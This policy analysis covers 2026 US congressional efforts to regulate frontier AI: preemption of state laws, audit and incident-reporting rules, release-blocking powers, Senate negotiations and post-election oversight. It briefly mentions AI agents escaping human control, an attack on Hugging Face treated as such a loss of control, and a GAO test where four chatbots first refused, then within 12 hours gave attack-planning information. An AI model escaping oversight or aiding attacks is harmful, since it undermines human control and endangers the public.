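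The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". An order could therefore apply to a model that was never released to customers. But it could be hard to show that a risk is imminent. If government testers found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company might argue that the danger was serious but not imminent, because nobody was known to be planning an attack.

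The June draft would have required the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for noncompliance, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The draft text, published by Trahan's office as *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defined acceptable protection against catastrophe partly in terms of a model's anticipated benefits. A company could try to justify weaker safeguards by predicting larger benefits, and developers tend to be optimistic about their own products.

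The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise, the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, but Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would require companies to report more safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

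### A ceiling or a floor for the states

Trahan's biggest change concerns preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same subject. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal rule does, or a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand.

The June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights would have survived. Trahan's office said federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. Her revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal law.

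Deadlines for reporting an incident show the difference between a federal ceiling and a federal floor. California normally allows 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will allow 72 hours. If Congress set a ceiling of seven days, a developer covered by both states' laws would have seven days in each, four more than New York's own law allows. If Congress set seven days as a floor, the developer would have seven days in California but still only 72 hours in New York.

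A federal law would be stricter than state law on some points. Twice-yearly audits would be more frequent than the annual ones Illinois will require from 2028, and a fine of $1 million a day could soon exceed California's maximum of $1 million per violation. The argument for a federal ceiling is that developers should not have to track different rules in every state. But New York modelled much of its law on California's, and both cover largely the same companies, so the rules differ less than they would if every state had written its own.

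Civil society groups, AI safety advocates and labour groups criticised the ceiling in the June draft. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Mother Jones that the state laws that do pass largely ask companies to write their own safety plans and then follow them, which is a reason not to overestimate what states would lose. Still, a ceiling would prevent states from passing anything better while it lasted, even if Congress failed to improve the federal rules.

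### Bills and negotiations in the Senate

Senator Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. The bill would create an AI Safety Board and give the government access to models 45 days before release. Schatz had led the 2024 letter to OpenAI, which Warner also signed. On 29 September, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

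Warner has a separate bill with a shorter period but more intrusive access. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights at least 21 days before release. The agency could then run its own tests without relying on the company's computers, but thieves would have another copy to target. Noncompliant companies would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. That minimum would be small for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, or about $55 million a day.

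Cruz was also negotiating a bill with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They were discussing a "duty of care", which would require a company to show that it takes reasonable precautions against harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary could demand proof and send government auditors to test the company's products. They were also considering letting the government block the release of an unsafe model, a decision the company could challenge in federal court.

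Unlike a list of required tests, a duty of care can cover dangers that legislators have not foreseen. But its strength depends on what counts as "reasonable", which Reuters could not establish. If the standard were what other developers normally do, a company could defend a weak test by showing that its competitors' tests were equally weak.

Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called the planned bill the most likely route to action in 2026 but reported that senators disagreed over how far it should go. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could even introduce a bill before the election.

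Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's top Democrat, has written a policy framework that, according to Crowell & Moring, would require developers to promptly report material incidents, including loss of control over autonomous agents, failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly count as a loss of control over agents. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

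| | FRONTIER Act | Trahan's revision | AI Safety Board bill | Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Companies that train frontier models, with lighter duties for others | No change reported | Developers of advanced models | AI companies, with the scope unsettled | AI developers |
| Required disclosures | Model information, risk plans and incidents | More incidents, and details of recursive self-improvement | Unclear | Proof of reasonable precautions, on demand | Material incidents, promptly |
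| Outside access | Review by government-licensed organisations | The same, with audits of self-improvement | Government access 45 days before release | Tests by government auditors | None reported |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | No change reported | Unclear | Under discussion, with a role for courts | None reported |
| Effect on state law | Replaces state frontier safety laws | Replaces only weaker ones | Unclear | Would block state laws on certain risks | Unclear |
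| Status | In a House committee | In preparation in November | Blocked on 29 September | Stalled by 29 September | Not a bill |

### The objections

On 16 September, Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a Senate bill from John Kennedy, a fellow Republican, that would have required a kill switch in advanced AI models. Paul fears that broad safety rules would burden ordinary uses of AI. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected the proposal as another delay.

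Paul's objection is a good reason to define the covered models carefully. It applies less to the FRONTIER Act, which places its main duties on companies that train frontier models rather than on the clinic that uses one. A narrow definition, however, would exclude less capable models that can still cause harm.

Others worry that regulation would let China catch up. If an American developer were six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival, a review that delayed every release by 45 days would use up a quarter of that lead. But the delay would be shorter if government testers worked while the company ran its own tests, and a requirement to publish a report need not delay a release at all. Thune argued that Congress could add guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race".

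An administration could use a power to block releases against a company it dislikes. But the government can already halt a model without publishing its reasons, as the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June showed. A statute that set a standard and let the company go to court could therefore give developers more protection than they have now. However, courts are slow, and a judge may hesitate to overrule officials who say classified tests showed a danger.

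### OpenAI's call for rules and Trump's opposition

On the day Hawley wrote to Altman, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, said the US "needs mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does," according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The company urged Congress to require testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports.

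This would be a real change because OpenAI could no longer drop such measures when they became inconvenient. It would also suit the company in some ways. A large developer already does much of this work and can afford the rest more easily than a small competitor, and a national law might replace stricter state ones. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, said both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. A power to stop releases would limit the company most, but Reuters' account of OpenAI's requests does not mention one.

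President Trump rejected the idea five days later. He called the fear that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and said strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also said existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute them, which suggests he would veto a new law.

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November. If every member voted and every Democrat supported a bill, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Getting past a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans for that. A bill with only Democratic support is therefore unlikely to become law while Trump is president.

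### After the November election

The new majorities can investigate without the president's signature. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres were a major factor in their choice. Democrats began announcing inquiries almost immediately. On election night, Senator Ed Markey predicted so many subpoenas that someone would need to "plant new forests" for them.

Democrats and outside groups say they want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents and how federal agencies use AI for surveillance. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has promised to investigate Nvidia's leadership and the administration's handling of chip exports. That inquiry concerns who may buy advanced chips rather than how developers test their models, but it will compete for the same committees' time.

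Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, is planning hearings on AI safety. At her request, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. All four at first refused to help plan attacks, but within 12 hours they produced information on targets, equipment and methods, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*.

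The office tested chatbots that were already on the market, so its findings could not affect their release. OpenAI replied that the testers had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its safeguards, but readers of the report could not check this.

Congress has not settled which committees will take the lead. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their authority. In November, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response. The caucus is an informal group without subpoena power, so it will depend on what companies choose to tell it.

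Some Democrats do not want to wait until January. After Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly feared their most powerful models could not be safely released, Schatz said it was "absolutely indefensible" to put the matter off until next year. Mark Kelly called for placing independent examiners inside the companies immediately, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

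Hawley will lose his chairmanship in January, and a Democratic successor will inherit any of his 16 questions from September that OpenAI has not answered. Under the present rules, the new chair could subpoena the answers with the senior Republican's consent or, without it, after a vote of the members, which the Democratic majority could win. Hawley could give that consent if he becomes the senior Republican.
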